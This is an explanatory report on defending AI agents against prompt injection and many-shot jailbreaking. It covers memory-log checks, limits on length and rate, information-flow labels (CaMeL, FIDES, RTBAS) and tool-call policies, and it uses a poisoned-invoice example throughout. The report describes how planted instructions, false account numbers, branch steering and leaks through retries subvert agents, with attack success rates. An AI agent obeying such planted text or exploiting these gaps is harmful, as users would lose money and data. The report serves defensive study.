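Here a_i is the action, x_i its subject, s_i its position in the task, and ‖ means "joined to". HMAC is a standard function that computes a short code from a text and a secret key *k*. Because each code depends on the previous one, an attacker who doesn't have the key can't change or insert an entry without breaking the chain. If the chain is broken, PoEM doesn't allow the skip.

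Rahman and Kim tested PoEM on three models from 2024, with tasks that involved adding medical records, answering questions and making purchases. The attacker reworded the false notes to avoid suspicious phrases. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Defence | Success of reworded attack | Legitimate skips preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| SENTINEL, a filter for suspicious wording | 99% | 67% |
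| Filter for unusual notes | 85% | 100% |
| Signatures | 99% | 100% |
| Always carry out the step | 0% | 0% |
| PoEM | 0% | 100% |

PoEM also had a 0% attack success rate on the other two models and never blocked a skip that the log supported. The check took about 1.5 milliseconds with 1,000 log entries. The 0% rates follow almost directly from the design, because the software doesn't allow a skip without a matching entry, whatever the model outputs. They are good evidence that the mechanism works as intended, but only for the decisions it controls.

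When a safety step is quick, it may be simpler to do it every time. PoEM is more useful when the step takes a lot of time or effort, such as a phone call or a request for human approval.

This design doesn't stop every attack. A false memory can still lead to a harmful action if the developer hasn't connected that action to the log. An attacker who steals the key, or who can trigger the genuine safety step, can create valid entries. Entries never expire by default, so a check from January would still count in June, even if the facts had changed. Entries also have no field for the result, so the developer has to make sure a failed check doesn't count as a reason to skip the next one.

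PoEM alone wouldn't check the false bank note, because the note is about a supplier and not something the assistant has done. But the company could require a phone call to the supplier before the first payment to any account, and let the assistant skip the call only if the log contains an earlier one. The log entry would have to name the account number as well as the supplier. Otherwise, last year's call about the old account would also let the assistant pay the attacker's account without a new call.

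## What do limits on the length and rate of text achieve?

Limits on length and rate help against attacks that need a lot of text or many attempts, but do little against a short planted instruction that works the first time. The best argument for a length limit is the risk from prompts filled with examples of bad behaviour, but newer defences reduce that risk without shortening prompts.

### Four kinds of limit

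| Limit | What it counts | Attack it could affect | Usual purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input cap | Tokens in one message or document | Prompts filled with many examples | Cost and speed, sometimes security |
| Output cap | Tokens in one reply | Copying out large amounts of data | Cost |
| Rate limit | Requests per user per hour or day | Repeated attempts, denial of service | Cost and fair access |
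| Step budget | Tool calls in one task | Long chains of harmful actions | Cost, and stopping agents stuck in a loop |

### Prompts filled with examples

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) describes an attack that became practical as context windows grew. During 2023, the largest windows went from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million. The attacker fills a prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds the real request at the end. The model continues the pattern, much as it would continue a list of sample translations. On Claude 2.0, the attack failed with 5 examples and worked consistently with 256. The success rate was still rising at prompt lengths of nearly 70,000 tokens.

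The whole attack fits into one turn, so a turn cap doesn't affect it but an input cap does. Anil and colleagues found that the model's resistance falls along a power law as the number of examples grows:

R(n) = −E[log P(harmful response | n examples)] = C·n^(−α) + K

- R is the resistance. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the harmful response, averaged over many requests. A value of 0 means the model is certain to comply.
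- n is the number of examples in the prompt.
- C sets the height of the curve, and so how well the model resists when there are few examples.
- α sets how fast resistance falls as examples are added.
- K is a floor that resistance never drops below, however long the prompt.

If K is 0, halving the number of examples multiplies resistance by 2^α. The table uses invented values (C = 4, α = 0.5, K = 0) and converts resistance back into a typical probability of compliance.

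| Examples that fit under the cap | Resistance | Probability of a harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.25 | 78% |
| 128 | 0.35 | 70% |
| 64 | 0.50 | 61% |
| 16 | 1.00 | 37% |
| 4 | 2.00 | 14% |
| 1 | 4.00 | 2% |

With these values, each halving of the cap raises resistance by 41%. Cutting a cap from 256 examples to 128 halves the space available to honest users but lowers the attacker's chances only from 78% to 70%. The cap has to be very tight to offer much protection.

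A moderate cap is more useful if the developer has trained the model to resist the attack. Anil and colleagues found that safety training raised the starting resistance but left α about the same, so the attack still worked with enough examples. If training doubled C from 4 to 8, the attacker would need four times as many examples for the same result, and a cap might rule that out. They accept that this could be enough for products with a limited context window. But they found that adding a second attack technique could reduce the number of examples needed, which would let the attack fit under the cap again.

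Anthropic's research summary, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), says the simplest way to prevent the attack entirely is to limit the context window, but Anthropic preferred a solution that let users keep the benefits of long inputs.

### Do the examples matter, or just the length?

In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested prompts of up to 128,000 tokens on several Llama and Qwen models. They filled the same space with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples and found that the attacks' success depended mainly on the length of the prompt, not on the number of examples. Harmless questions and answers often worked as well as harmful ones, and on some models meaningless filler text did too.

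These results favour a cap on tokens over a filter that counts suspicious examples, but they make the cap hard to choose. When the prompt began with a manipulative instruction, the success rate typically peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum length. A cap of 64,000 tokens would prevent the later rise but not the earlier peak. Preventing the peak as well would mean rejecting messages of about 400 words.

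This pattern doesn't fit a simple power law, perhaps because the developers had trained these newer models against many-example attacks. A version of Llama 3.1 8B without that later training behaved more as expected from the 2024 research, with harmful examples working better than harmless ones.

### Defences that leave the length alone

Anil and colleagues tried adding a warning before and after the user's prompt. In one test with 205 examples, this cut the attack success rate from 61% to 2%. They didn't measure how the warning affected ordinary use.

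In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) reproduced the power law on Llama 3.1 8B, though Panickssery had also worked on the original study. They combined two defences. The software removes the special markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's, so an attacker has to imitate them with ordinary text. The developer also trains the model on attacks that end in a proper refusal, including attacks with imitation markers.

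On three sets of harmful questions, the original model responded acceptably to 54% to 79% of the longest attacks, and the trained model to 96% to 99%. Training also flattened the curve, which the 2024 research had failed to do. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this to the imitation markers in their training data. The trained model refused fewer harmless requests than the original, but automated judges preferred the original's replies in long ordinary conversations.

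The model's context window held only 8,192 tokens. For one set of questions, Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that the attack would start working again at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. If that estimate is right, a product with a larger window might still need a cap, but the cap could be high.

A simpler defence appeared in May 2026. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, add one fixed example of a harmful request and a refusal at the end of every prompt. These are the attack success rates with 32 harmful examples:

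| Model | No defence | One refusal added |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% |

The defence worked much better with the refusal at the end of the prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, attacks succeeded 58.0% of the time with the refusal at the start and 42.5% with it in the middle. Placing it at the end kept the rate at about 4% or lower, even with 256 harmful examples. The defence added about 0.05 seconds per request and hardly changed the model's scores on ordinary tasks.

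The undefended figures are less certain. For Qwen2.5 7B with 32 examples, the figure is 39.5% in the main results but 22.0% in a separate test of prompt length, which reaches 39.5% only at 256 examples. Chen and colleagues also don't study attackers who adapt to the defence, leaving them for future work.

In the same paper, the attack prompts with the refusal included averaged between 1,647 and 5,330 tokens, depending on the model, or roughly 1,200 to 4,000 words. An input cap low enough to exclude them would also exclude many contracts, reports and long email threads. For most products, adding a refusal or training the model looks like a much better option.

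### Short instructions and short secrets

An input cap is even less effective against indirect prompt injection, because an injected instruction can be a single sentence. In *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026), the inserted adversarial text had a median length of 16 to 19 words, depending on the task. More text doesn't necessarily help the attacker. In one test in *Antares-Smaug* (2026), a single planted sentence worked on 51% of items and eight copies of it worked on 44%. A cap on the length of each email might keep out a long document, but it would let through the hidden instruction in the bookkeeper's twelfth invoice.

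Output caps have a similar weakness, because any usable cap leaves room for a stolen password or a tool call that pays the wrong account.

A cap on reply length can slow down someone who wants the model to copy out a large amount of data. If each reply is capped at 1,000 tokens, a customer list of one million tokens would take 1,000 replies, which a rate limit could interrupt. But if the agent can attach files to emails, it can send the whole list with one short tool call, and the list never counts towards the cap.

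Output caps are more useful against attacks that raise the cost of running an agent. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of injections on live websites, notes that some attackers try to slow agents down by making them reason unnecessarily. A cap that includes the model's written reasoning limits how much one such attack can cost.

### How repeated attempts add up

Rate limits matter because an attack that usually fails may succeed if someone keeps trying. If each of *k* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, as with repeated readings of an injection.

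| Success per attempt | 3 attempts | 10 attempts | 35 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| 2% | 6% | 18% | 51% | 87% |
| 20% | 49% | 89% | over 99% | over 99% |

A defence that stops 98% of attempts offers little protection against someone who can try a hundred times. To keep the chance that at least one attempt succeeds below 5%, an operator could allow only two attempts if each has a 2% chance of success, but 51 if each has a 0.1% chance.

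A daily limit also only delays a patient attacker. An attacker who makes ten attempts a day, each with a 2% chance of success, has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once within ten days. The delay is useful if the operator uses it to notice the failed attempts and close the account. *LaCache* (2026), which analyses attacks on systems that store and reuse model answers, points out that an attacker who needs many attempts is easier to detect with ordinary monitoring.

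Attempts aren't always independent. An average success rate of 2% could mean that every request has a 2% chance of working, or that one request in fifty always works and the rest never do. In the second case, repeating the same request doesn't help the attacker.

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, found that injection attempts against a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, were close to independent of each other. The most effective type of injection worked about half the time. They estimated that an attacker using it would succeed 86.1% of the time within three attempts and 99.6% within ten. Resending the same prompt was less effective, at 93.6% within ten attempts.

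An attacker who learns from failures might do better than the formula predicts, though the evidence is mixed. In early experiments for *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), an automated attacker that could see its previous failures did no better over ten turns than ten independent first attempts would have.

In *BrowseSafe++*, by contrast, revision made a large difference on most models. Chen and colleagues started with injections based on ones from real websites and let an automated attacker revise each one, for up to 64 attempts in total. The third column below shows the result of applying the formula to the success rate of the first attempt.

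| Agent's model | First attempt | 64 attempts, if independent | Up to 64 attempts, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.23% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 31% | 95.41% |

The formula greatly overestimates how often the attack succeeds against Claude Sonnet 5, probably because every version of the attack failed on many tasks. It greatly underestimates success against the other two, where revised injections worked much better than the originals. An operator therefore can't work out a safe number of attempts from the success rate of the first attempt alone.

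### Why a limit on the user doesn't limit a third party

A rate limit on the bookkeeper's requests doesn't constrain the author of a poisoned invoice, who makes no requests. Someone who plants text on a popular web page doesn't need many attempts from any single account either. If 1,000 users' assistants each read the page once and the injection works 2% of the time, about 20 assistants will follow the injected instructions, even though no user made more than one request.

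As with a turn cap, the attacker can also practise on another system and publish only the version that worked there, so the victim's operator would never see the failed attempts.

A limit tied to the source of the text makes more sense here. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a contest in which teams tried to manipulate an email assistant, successful teams averaged 89 submissions before their first success against a text classifier and 506 against a language model acting as the detector. If a mail server accepted ten messages a day from each unknown sender, 506 attempts from one address would take about seven weeks. But the number of attempts varied enormously between teams, and a sender with fifty addresses could send 506 messages in about two days.

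### Budgets for steps and approvals

A step budget limits how much an agent can do after an injection, but doesn't determine whether the agent obeys it. Rashidi varied the number of turns an agent could take and concluded that a shorter limit doesn't reduce the risk from tool results the agent can still reach. Any budget that allows even one tool call lets the agent reach an injection in the first result.

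The legitimate task may also need more steps than the attack. To handle twelve invoices for the bookkeeper, the mail assistant might search the inbox once, open twelve messages and draft twelve payments, which takes 25 tool calls. Forwarding the inbox to a stranger might take one. A budget of 25 calls would still allow the forwarding if the assistant skipped part of the invoice work, and a budget of 10 would be too small to finish the invoices.

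A budget for one risky kind of step can be much more useful. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated an agent that an attacker fully controlled and that kept asking a human reviewer to approve harmful actions. The reviewer, who was the only protection, caught 90% of harmful requests at first but became less reliable as requests accumulated. In some versions of the simulation, ordinary software allowed a fixed number of approval requests per task and refused the rest.

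| Approval requests allowed per task | Attacks that led to a severe action | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 37.4% | 99.4% |
| 4 | 73.2% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| No limit | 100% | 99.5% |

This is mostly because each additional harmful request gives the reviewer another chance to make a mistake. Even a reviewer who never tires and misses one harmful request in ten has a 93% chance of approving at least one of 25 harmful requests. The exact percentages depend on assumptions about the reviewer, which Aljumaily and colleagues didn't test on people.

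The simulated tasks were also short, with one to three planned tool calls each. The bookkeeper has eleven genuine payments to approve, so a budget of one or two requests would work only if the assistant submitted the payments as a batch. The bookkeeper might not notice one wrong account number in a batch.

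## Can a system control what untrusted text is allowed to influence?

A system can largely control what untrusted text influences by tracking where each piece of data came from and refusing actions that depend on an untrusted source. A limit on length can't do this, because it treats a stranger's email and the user's own request alike. In tests, this kind of tracking has stopped nearly every planted instruction, but strict versions have also cut the share of ordinary tasks that agents complete by nearly half. Tracking also can't establish whether permitted data is true.

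### Labels for trust and secrecy

The technique, information-flow control, dates from the 1970s. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to agents. In the paper's system, every piece of data carries a trust label, either "trusted" or "untrusted", and a secrecy label listing the people who may read it.

When the system combines two pieces of data, the result takes the more restrictive label of each type. Anything made partly from untrusted data is untrusted. Only people who may read both pieces may read the result:

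readers(result) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ana, Ben and Carl may read one document and Ben, Carl and Dina may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of the two.

Before the agent acts, ordinary software checks the labels against rules such as these:

- **Trust:** an action with consequences may go ahead only if the decision to take it and the values in it came from trusted data.
- **Secrecy:** the agent may send information only if every recipient is on the list of permitted readers.

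The secrecy rule can't prevent an attacker from taking over the agent, but it limits what the agent can then leak. Neither rule requires anyone to recognise an attack, because a stranger's harmless email gets the same label as a malicious one.

### The twelfth invoice under these rules

The mail assistant's data might carry these labels:

| Data | Trust | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The bookkeeper's request | Trusted | Finance staff |
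| Approved supplier list | Trusted | Finance staff |
| Each genuine invoice | Untrusted | Finance staff and that supplier |
| The poisoned twelfth message | Untrusted | Finance staff and its sender |
| A summary of all twelve | Untrusted | Finance staff |

If the hidden instruction is to forward the inbox to a stranger, both rules block it, because the stranger isn't a permitted reader and the decision to forward came from an untrusted email. If the email supplies a false account number, the trust rule blocks the payment.

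The trust rule also blocks the eleven genuine payments, because their amounts and account numbers came from outsiders too. If the assistant took the account numbers from the approved supplier list, the amounts would still be untrusted. Under the strictest version of the rules, the account numbers could be untrusted as well, because a tool's result also inherits the label of whatever the agent searched for. If the assistant looks up a supplier by the name in an email, the account number comes back untrusted even though the list is trusted, because the sender chose which supplier gets the money.

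The company therefore needs exceptions. It could accept any account on the approved list, however the assistant chose it, and accept an untrusted amount below some limit. A sender could still cause a payment to the wrong supplier or for the wrong amount, but not to an account outside the list.

In an ordinary agent, an untrusted email stays in the context, so all the agent's later actions are untrusted. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that after an agent has taken in untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger an action with consequences. For the agent to remain useful under this rule, the model that chooses its actions has to avoid reading the text at all.

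### One model plans and another reads

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, by the software developer Willison (2023), describes a design that divides the work between two models. The planning model receives the user's instructions and can request tool calls, but never receives untrusted text. The reading model processes that text and has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them.

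Suppose the bookkeeper asks for a summary of the latest email:

1. The planning model asks for the email. The controller fetches it, stores it under the name VAR1 and tells the planning model only that name.
2. The planning model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the email to the reading model and stores the summary as VAR2.
3. The planning model asks the controller to display VAR2, and the bookkeeper sees the summary.

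This is stricter than AgentSys, whose main agent sees the values its workers extract. Willison allows one exception, for answers from a fixed set of categories that the controller can check. He called his own solution "pretty bad" because it would make assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use.

The design also has a gap, which researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out two years later. A malicious email can't make the planning model call an extra tool, but it can make the reading model return the attacker's account number as VAR3. The planning model never sees what VAR3 contains, so it would send the payment to the attacker.

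### How CaMeL runs a request

The DeepMind researchers' answer was CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", which adds labels to the dual-model design. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it turns a request into a small program. For the bookkeeper's request, a simplified program might look like this:

```
messages = search_inbox("invoices this week")
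for message in messages:
    invoice = ask_reader("Find the account and amount", message)
    draft_payment(invoice.account, invoice.amount)
```

The system then works as follows:

1. The planning model writes the whole program from the bookkeeper's request and the descriptions of the tools. It hasn't seen any email, and it won't see any later.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It searches the inbox and stores the messages.
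3. The interpreter labels each message. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the two labels as "Sources", for where a value came from, and "Readers", for who may read it.
4. The reading model extracts an account number and an amount from each message. Both values inherit the message's labels, and so does anything the program calculates from them.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that receives the proposed call, its values and their labels. The function allows or denies the call.

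If the payment policy requires a trusted account number, it denies the payment to the attacker's account. The system could also ask the bookkeeper to approve an unknown account. The policy check is an enforced rule that doesn't involve a language model.

### What exactly does CaMeL guarantee?

CaMeL guarantees that the agent follows only paths that were in the program before it read any untrusted data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this control-flow integrity. Untrusted text can still determine which of those paths the agent takes. For example, if the program pays overdue invoices today and schedules the others, an email can affect whether an invoice is paid today or scheduled, but it can't add a step that forwards the inbox.

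This part of the guarantee doesn't cover the values in a tool call. The policies can restrict those values, but only if someone has written the relevant rules. With no policies, CaMeL would send the payment to the false account.

The guarantee also becomes weak when the program allows almost anything. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found an example when they tested CaMeL without policies. The task was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that could call any tool, depending on the file's contents. An attacker who controlled the file could then choose the tool, just as with an undefended agent.

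### What do CaMeL's protections cost?

Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL with two recent models on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, repeating each task three times. The attack figures include only the runs that finished.

| Model | Policies | Benign utility | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 66.7% | 239 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 37.5% | 231 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 70.8% | 378 of 382 |
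| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 37.5% | 357 of 357 |

The fixed program stopped nearly all the attacks by itself. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool call or file that a program for the user's task would not normally include. Turning the policies on blocked the few remaining attacks but almost halved the number of completed tasks. On these figures alone, the policies seem to block too few additional attacks to justify the lost tasks, though AgentDojo probably understates how much they help against false account numbers because it mostly tests planted instructions.

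Even without policies, CaMeL makes agents less useful. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks that several agents complete together. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a plan too early. A CaMeL agent can only do what its program already provides for, so it can't add a step when it finds something unexpected, as an ordinary agent can.

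The planning model also has to write code that handles a tool's results before it has seen any of them. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to give every tool a full description of the results it returns to get reasonable performance.

### FIDES plans one step at a time

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, in which the planning model chooses one action at a time and receives the result before choosing the next, rather than writing a whole program in advance. The software hides only the parts of a result that would make the context's label more restrictive. In a list of bank transactions, for example, the planning model might see the dates and amounts but only a variable name in place of each description, because an outsider could have written the description.

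The planning model can open a hidden value, but doing so makes the context untrusted, and the policies then block many later actions. It can instead have a separate reading model extract what it needs into another hidden variable.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. These are the benign utility figures:

| Setting | Undefended agent | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
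|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

After Costa and colleagues removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged, 152 attacks succeeded against the undefended agent. Without label checks, 21 still succeeded against FIDES, because nothing prevented the planning model from reading a poisoned value and continuing the task. With the checks, no attack succeeded against either FIDES or the ordinary agent. The checks therefore provided the security, and hiding the data recovered some of the usefulness lost to the checks, except on travel tasks.

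FIDES did better on the travel tasks with a better model, completing 68% of them with OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers. But some failures were the intended result of the policies. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the label checks are designed to prevent.

The test also gave FIDES an advantage that a real product wouldn't have. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company has to label its data without knowing which fields attackers will try.

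Developers can already use FIDES, which Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced as part of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Google says the separate model that checks the Chrome browser agent's actions was partly inspired by CaMeL and the dual-model design. But the agent's main planning model still reads web pages, so Chrome doesn't get CaMeL's guarantee.

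### RTBAS hides what the next step doesn't need

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ordinary agent but is designed to stop labels from spreading through its whole history. It relies on the observation that a tool call usually depends on only a few earlier passages. Before each call, a screener picks out those passages and the software masks the rest, so the call inherits labels only from the unmasked passages. If any of these is untrusted and the action is sensitive, the system asks the user.

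The screener can be another language model, or a small neural network that estimates how strongly each passage affects the output. Mistakes by either should mostly make the system less useful rather than less secure. An email the screener wrongly masks can't influence the next call, while one it wrongly keeps leaves the untrusted label in place, so the system asks the user an unnecessary question.

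RTBAS prevented every AgentDojo attack that violated its policies and lost less than 2% of utility under attack. These results aren't directly comparable with those for FIDES, because the FIDES results measure ordinary use and RTBAS can ask the user about an action that another system would refuse. For some requests, asking is unavoidable. If someone asks an agent to find a recipe and buy the ingredients, an untrusted web page has to influence the purchase.

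### How much influence fits into an answer?

The reading model's influence depends partly on the form of its answers. If ordinary software accepts only *n* possible answers, one answer can carry at most log₂ *n* bits of information.

| Permitted answer | Possible answers | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| One of 16 categories | 16 | 4 bits |
| A ten-digit account number | 10 billion | About 33 bits |
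| 20 tokens of free text, from a vocabulary of 100,000 | 10¹⁰⁰ | About 332 bits |

A planted instruction can't fit into one bit or four, but it easily fits into 20 tokens, and the amount of information that text can carry increases with its length. Costa and colleagues therefore include the type of an answer in its label, so that a policy can allow an untrusted yes or no to affect an action while blocking untrusted text. In one of their examples, an assistant has to create a calendar event if an email requests a meeting. The model that reads the email returns only yes or no, and the planning model uses that answer to choose the next step. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests, so its benefits there are unknown.

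The number of bits doesn't measure the possible damage. A one-bit answer to "should we pay this?" is enough to approve an $88,000 invoice.

Small answers also add up across messages, so twelve yes-or-no answers, one per message, can carry up to 12 bits, which allows 4,096 combinations. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL can leak secrets through this kind of repetition. CaMeL can retry when a policy blocks a program, and whether the policy blocks it may depend on secret data. Each attempt can reveal one bit, so 34 attempts could reveal a ten-digit number. Peters-Gill and colleagues' version doesn't retry, which closes this particular leak.

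### False values and false summaries

Labels record where a value came from, so they can't show whether a source, trusted or untrusted, is giving false information. Garby and colleagues encountered this limit with their agent, Randori. They gave a computer-checked proof that its underlying software handles labels correctly, and the agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request.

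Randori was allowed to accept some untrusted data when a task required it. Without this permission, it blocked the attack but also couldn't do the genuine version of the task. According to Garby and colleagues, one of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation was the same case, which CaMeL's developers considered outside its scope. The other only quoted hotel reviews in a way that the benchmark counted as an attack.

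Summaries have a similar weakness. Costa and colleagues note that one malicious email could make the reading model return an empty summary of several messages. If the assistant only shows the summary to the bookkeeper, the policies may not apply, because FIDES doesn't treat a reply to the user as an action with consequences. The bookkeeper might then miss a real invoice or believe a false warning.

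False information can also push an agent down a harmful path that the program already contains. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. They adapted CaMeL to agents that look at a screen and click. Such an agent needs a program with instructions for many possible screens. These programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks.

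One of those branches might close a cookie notice if one appears. An attacker can draw a fake notice inside an advertisement, and the agent will click the advertisement without leaving its program. Policies are hard to write for this case because a click might log the user in or delete a file, depending on its position.

CaMeL and FIDES don't protect against the user, because they treat the user's request as trusted. Their labels therefore don't stop a dishonest bookkeeper from misusing the system. An honest bookkeeper can also cause trouble by pasting a stranger's text into the request, which the system then treats as the bookkeeper's own words.

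### Where the tracking fails

Labels protect data only while the software keeps track of them. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that agents that each run CaMeL can lose these labels when they pass work to one another. A user asked the agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent read the database, which contained a planted instruction. A coordinating agent put the resulting summary into its instructions to a third agent, which handled messages. The third agent treated everything in those instructions as trusted and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

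The solution was to send instructions and data separately, so that the receiving agent's planning model never reads the data. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. Without CaMeL, the success rate varied widely between models, from 36.1% for GPT-4.1 to 0% for GPT-5.5.

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's interpreter. Inserting an untrusted value into a longer text could make the value count as trusted. A program could also reveal a secret through a line it skips. Suppose a variable starts as "rich", and the program changes it to "not rich" if a secret bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so the interpreter never marks the variable as secret. Anyone who sees "rich" then learns something about the balance. An outsider would struggle to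 exploit this, because the planning model that writes the program doesn't read the outsider's text.

FIDES doesn't try to track all the indirect ways untrusted data can influence an agent's actions. In tests reported in *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), it missed 23 of 40 cases in which untrusted data had affected an action through the agent's decisions. It also raised false alarms in 94 of 140 cases in which the data had not influenced the action. Stricter tracking might miss fewer cases, but it would probably raise more false alarms.

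### Who writes the policies?

Spreading labels make a system less useful only if its policies act on them, so much depends on how well those policies are written. In *SPA* (2026), which also plans before reading and then checks labels, turning the checks on lowered benign utility from 53.0% to 29.0%, while the attack success rate fell only from 0.4% to 0.0%.

CaMeL's developers acknowledge that users have to specify and maintain the policies. This worries Willison, who finds such rules hard to get right even with two decades of experience in application security. Asking the user about every doubtful action avoids some of this work but brings back reviewer fatigue.

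Better planning can reduce the number of refusals. CaMeL checks a policy only when the program reaches the relevant tool call, so a long task may fail at its last step. *CaMeLoT* checks some rules before the program starts. For example, if a rule requires approval before the agent disconnects a computer from the network, and the program has no approval step, the software reports the problem and the planning model revises the program. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) similarly found that a planner that knew the policies completed more tasks and needed less human approval than systems that enforced the same policies without informing the planner.

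Someone at the bookkeeper's company still has to set its policies, including whether an amount from an email is acceptable, up to what limit, and who may add a new account to the supplier list.

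## How are permitted and forbidden actions defined and enforced?

Operators can define permitted and forbidden actions as rules about tool calls, which ordinary software checks before it carries out each call. A list of permitted calls is much safer than a list of forbidden ones, because it also blocks harmful actions nobody foresaw. Operators can instead put the rules in the prompt. This has reduced attacks considerably in some tests, but models sometimes fail to follow the rules, and software that summarises a long conversation can drop them. Even when software enforces the rules, an attacker can still do anything the permitted calls allow, and several permitted calls can together produce a forbidden result.

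### Why do lists of forbidden actions fail?

A list of forbidden actions stops only the actions that somebody thought to include. Suppose the company wants to stop the mail assistant from sending the inbox to strangers, so it forbids the "forward message" tool. A manipulated assistant could still copy the messages into a new email. If the company also forbids new emails to outsiders, the assistant could achieve the same effect by sharing a folder or putting the text in a calendar invitation.

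With a list of permitted actions, the software blocks the shared folder and the invitation because no rule allows them. If the mail provider adds another way to share messages next year, the software blocks that too until someone at the company permits it. It also blocks legitimate work that nobody foresaw, but users will complain when a permission is missing. If the company instead lists forbidden actions and leaves one out, the gap may go unnoticed until an attacker uses it.

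A list of permitted actions can still fail if one item is too broad. For example, permission to "run a command" on a computer can include reading files, installing programs and contacting other machines, so a list with that item permits almost everything.

### A policy for the mail assistant

A small policy for the mail assistant might look like this in simplified notation:

```
allow search_inbox, open_message  if mailbox = invoices
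allow look_up_supplier
allow send_email                  if every recipient is in finance_staff
allow draft_payment               if account is in approved_suppliers
                                  and amount <= 5,000 euros
                                  and drafted_today + amount <= 20,000 euros
refuse everything else
```

The payment program keeps the supplier list and the day's total, and the assistant can't edit either. If a payment breaks one of the conditions, the program can hold it for a second person in the finance department to approve.

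These rules stop both attacks in the twelfth invoice, because the stranger isn't on the finance staff and the false account isn't on the supplier list. The policy doesn't require tracking where the account number came from, so it is simpler than one based on trust labels.

It also doesn't prevent all harm. A supplier on the list could still overcharge by a few thousand euros, and planted text could make the assistant write a misleading summary.

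### How Progent checks a tool call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, built a system that enforces rules of this kind. Progent sits between the agent and its tools and handles each call as follows:

1. It finds the rules for the tool that the agent wants to use.
2. It checks the "forbid" rules first. If the call meets the conditions of one of them, Progent blocks it.
3. It then checks the "allow" rules, and lets the call through if it meets the conditions of one of those.
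4. If no rule applies, it blocks the call.

After blocking a call, Progent can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message so that the agent can try something else.

The right permissions depend on the task, and few companies could write a new policy for every request. Progent therefore has a language model write the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything from outside. The model can propose changes as the agent learns more, but ordinary software decides which changes need approval. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

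A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The new policy must not allow any call that the old one refused. Shi and colleagues call a change that meets this rule a narrowing and any other change an expansion. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can all be true at once, compares the two policies.

In their example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice.

| What the agent has just read | Proposed change to the policy | Result |
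|---|---|---|
| Alice's email, which asks for a summary of recent mail on Slack | Allow reading recent mail, looking up the user's Slack name and sending Slack messages | Expansion, needs approval |
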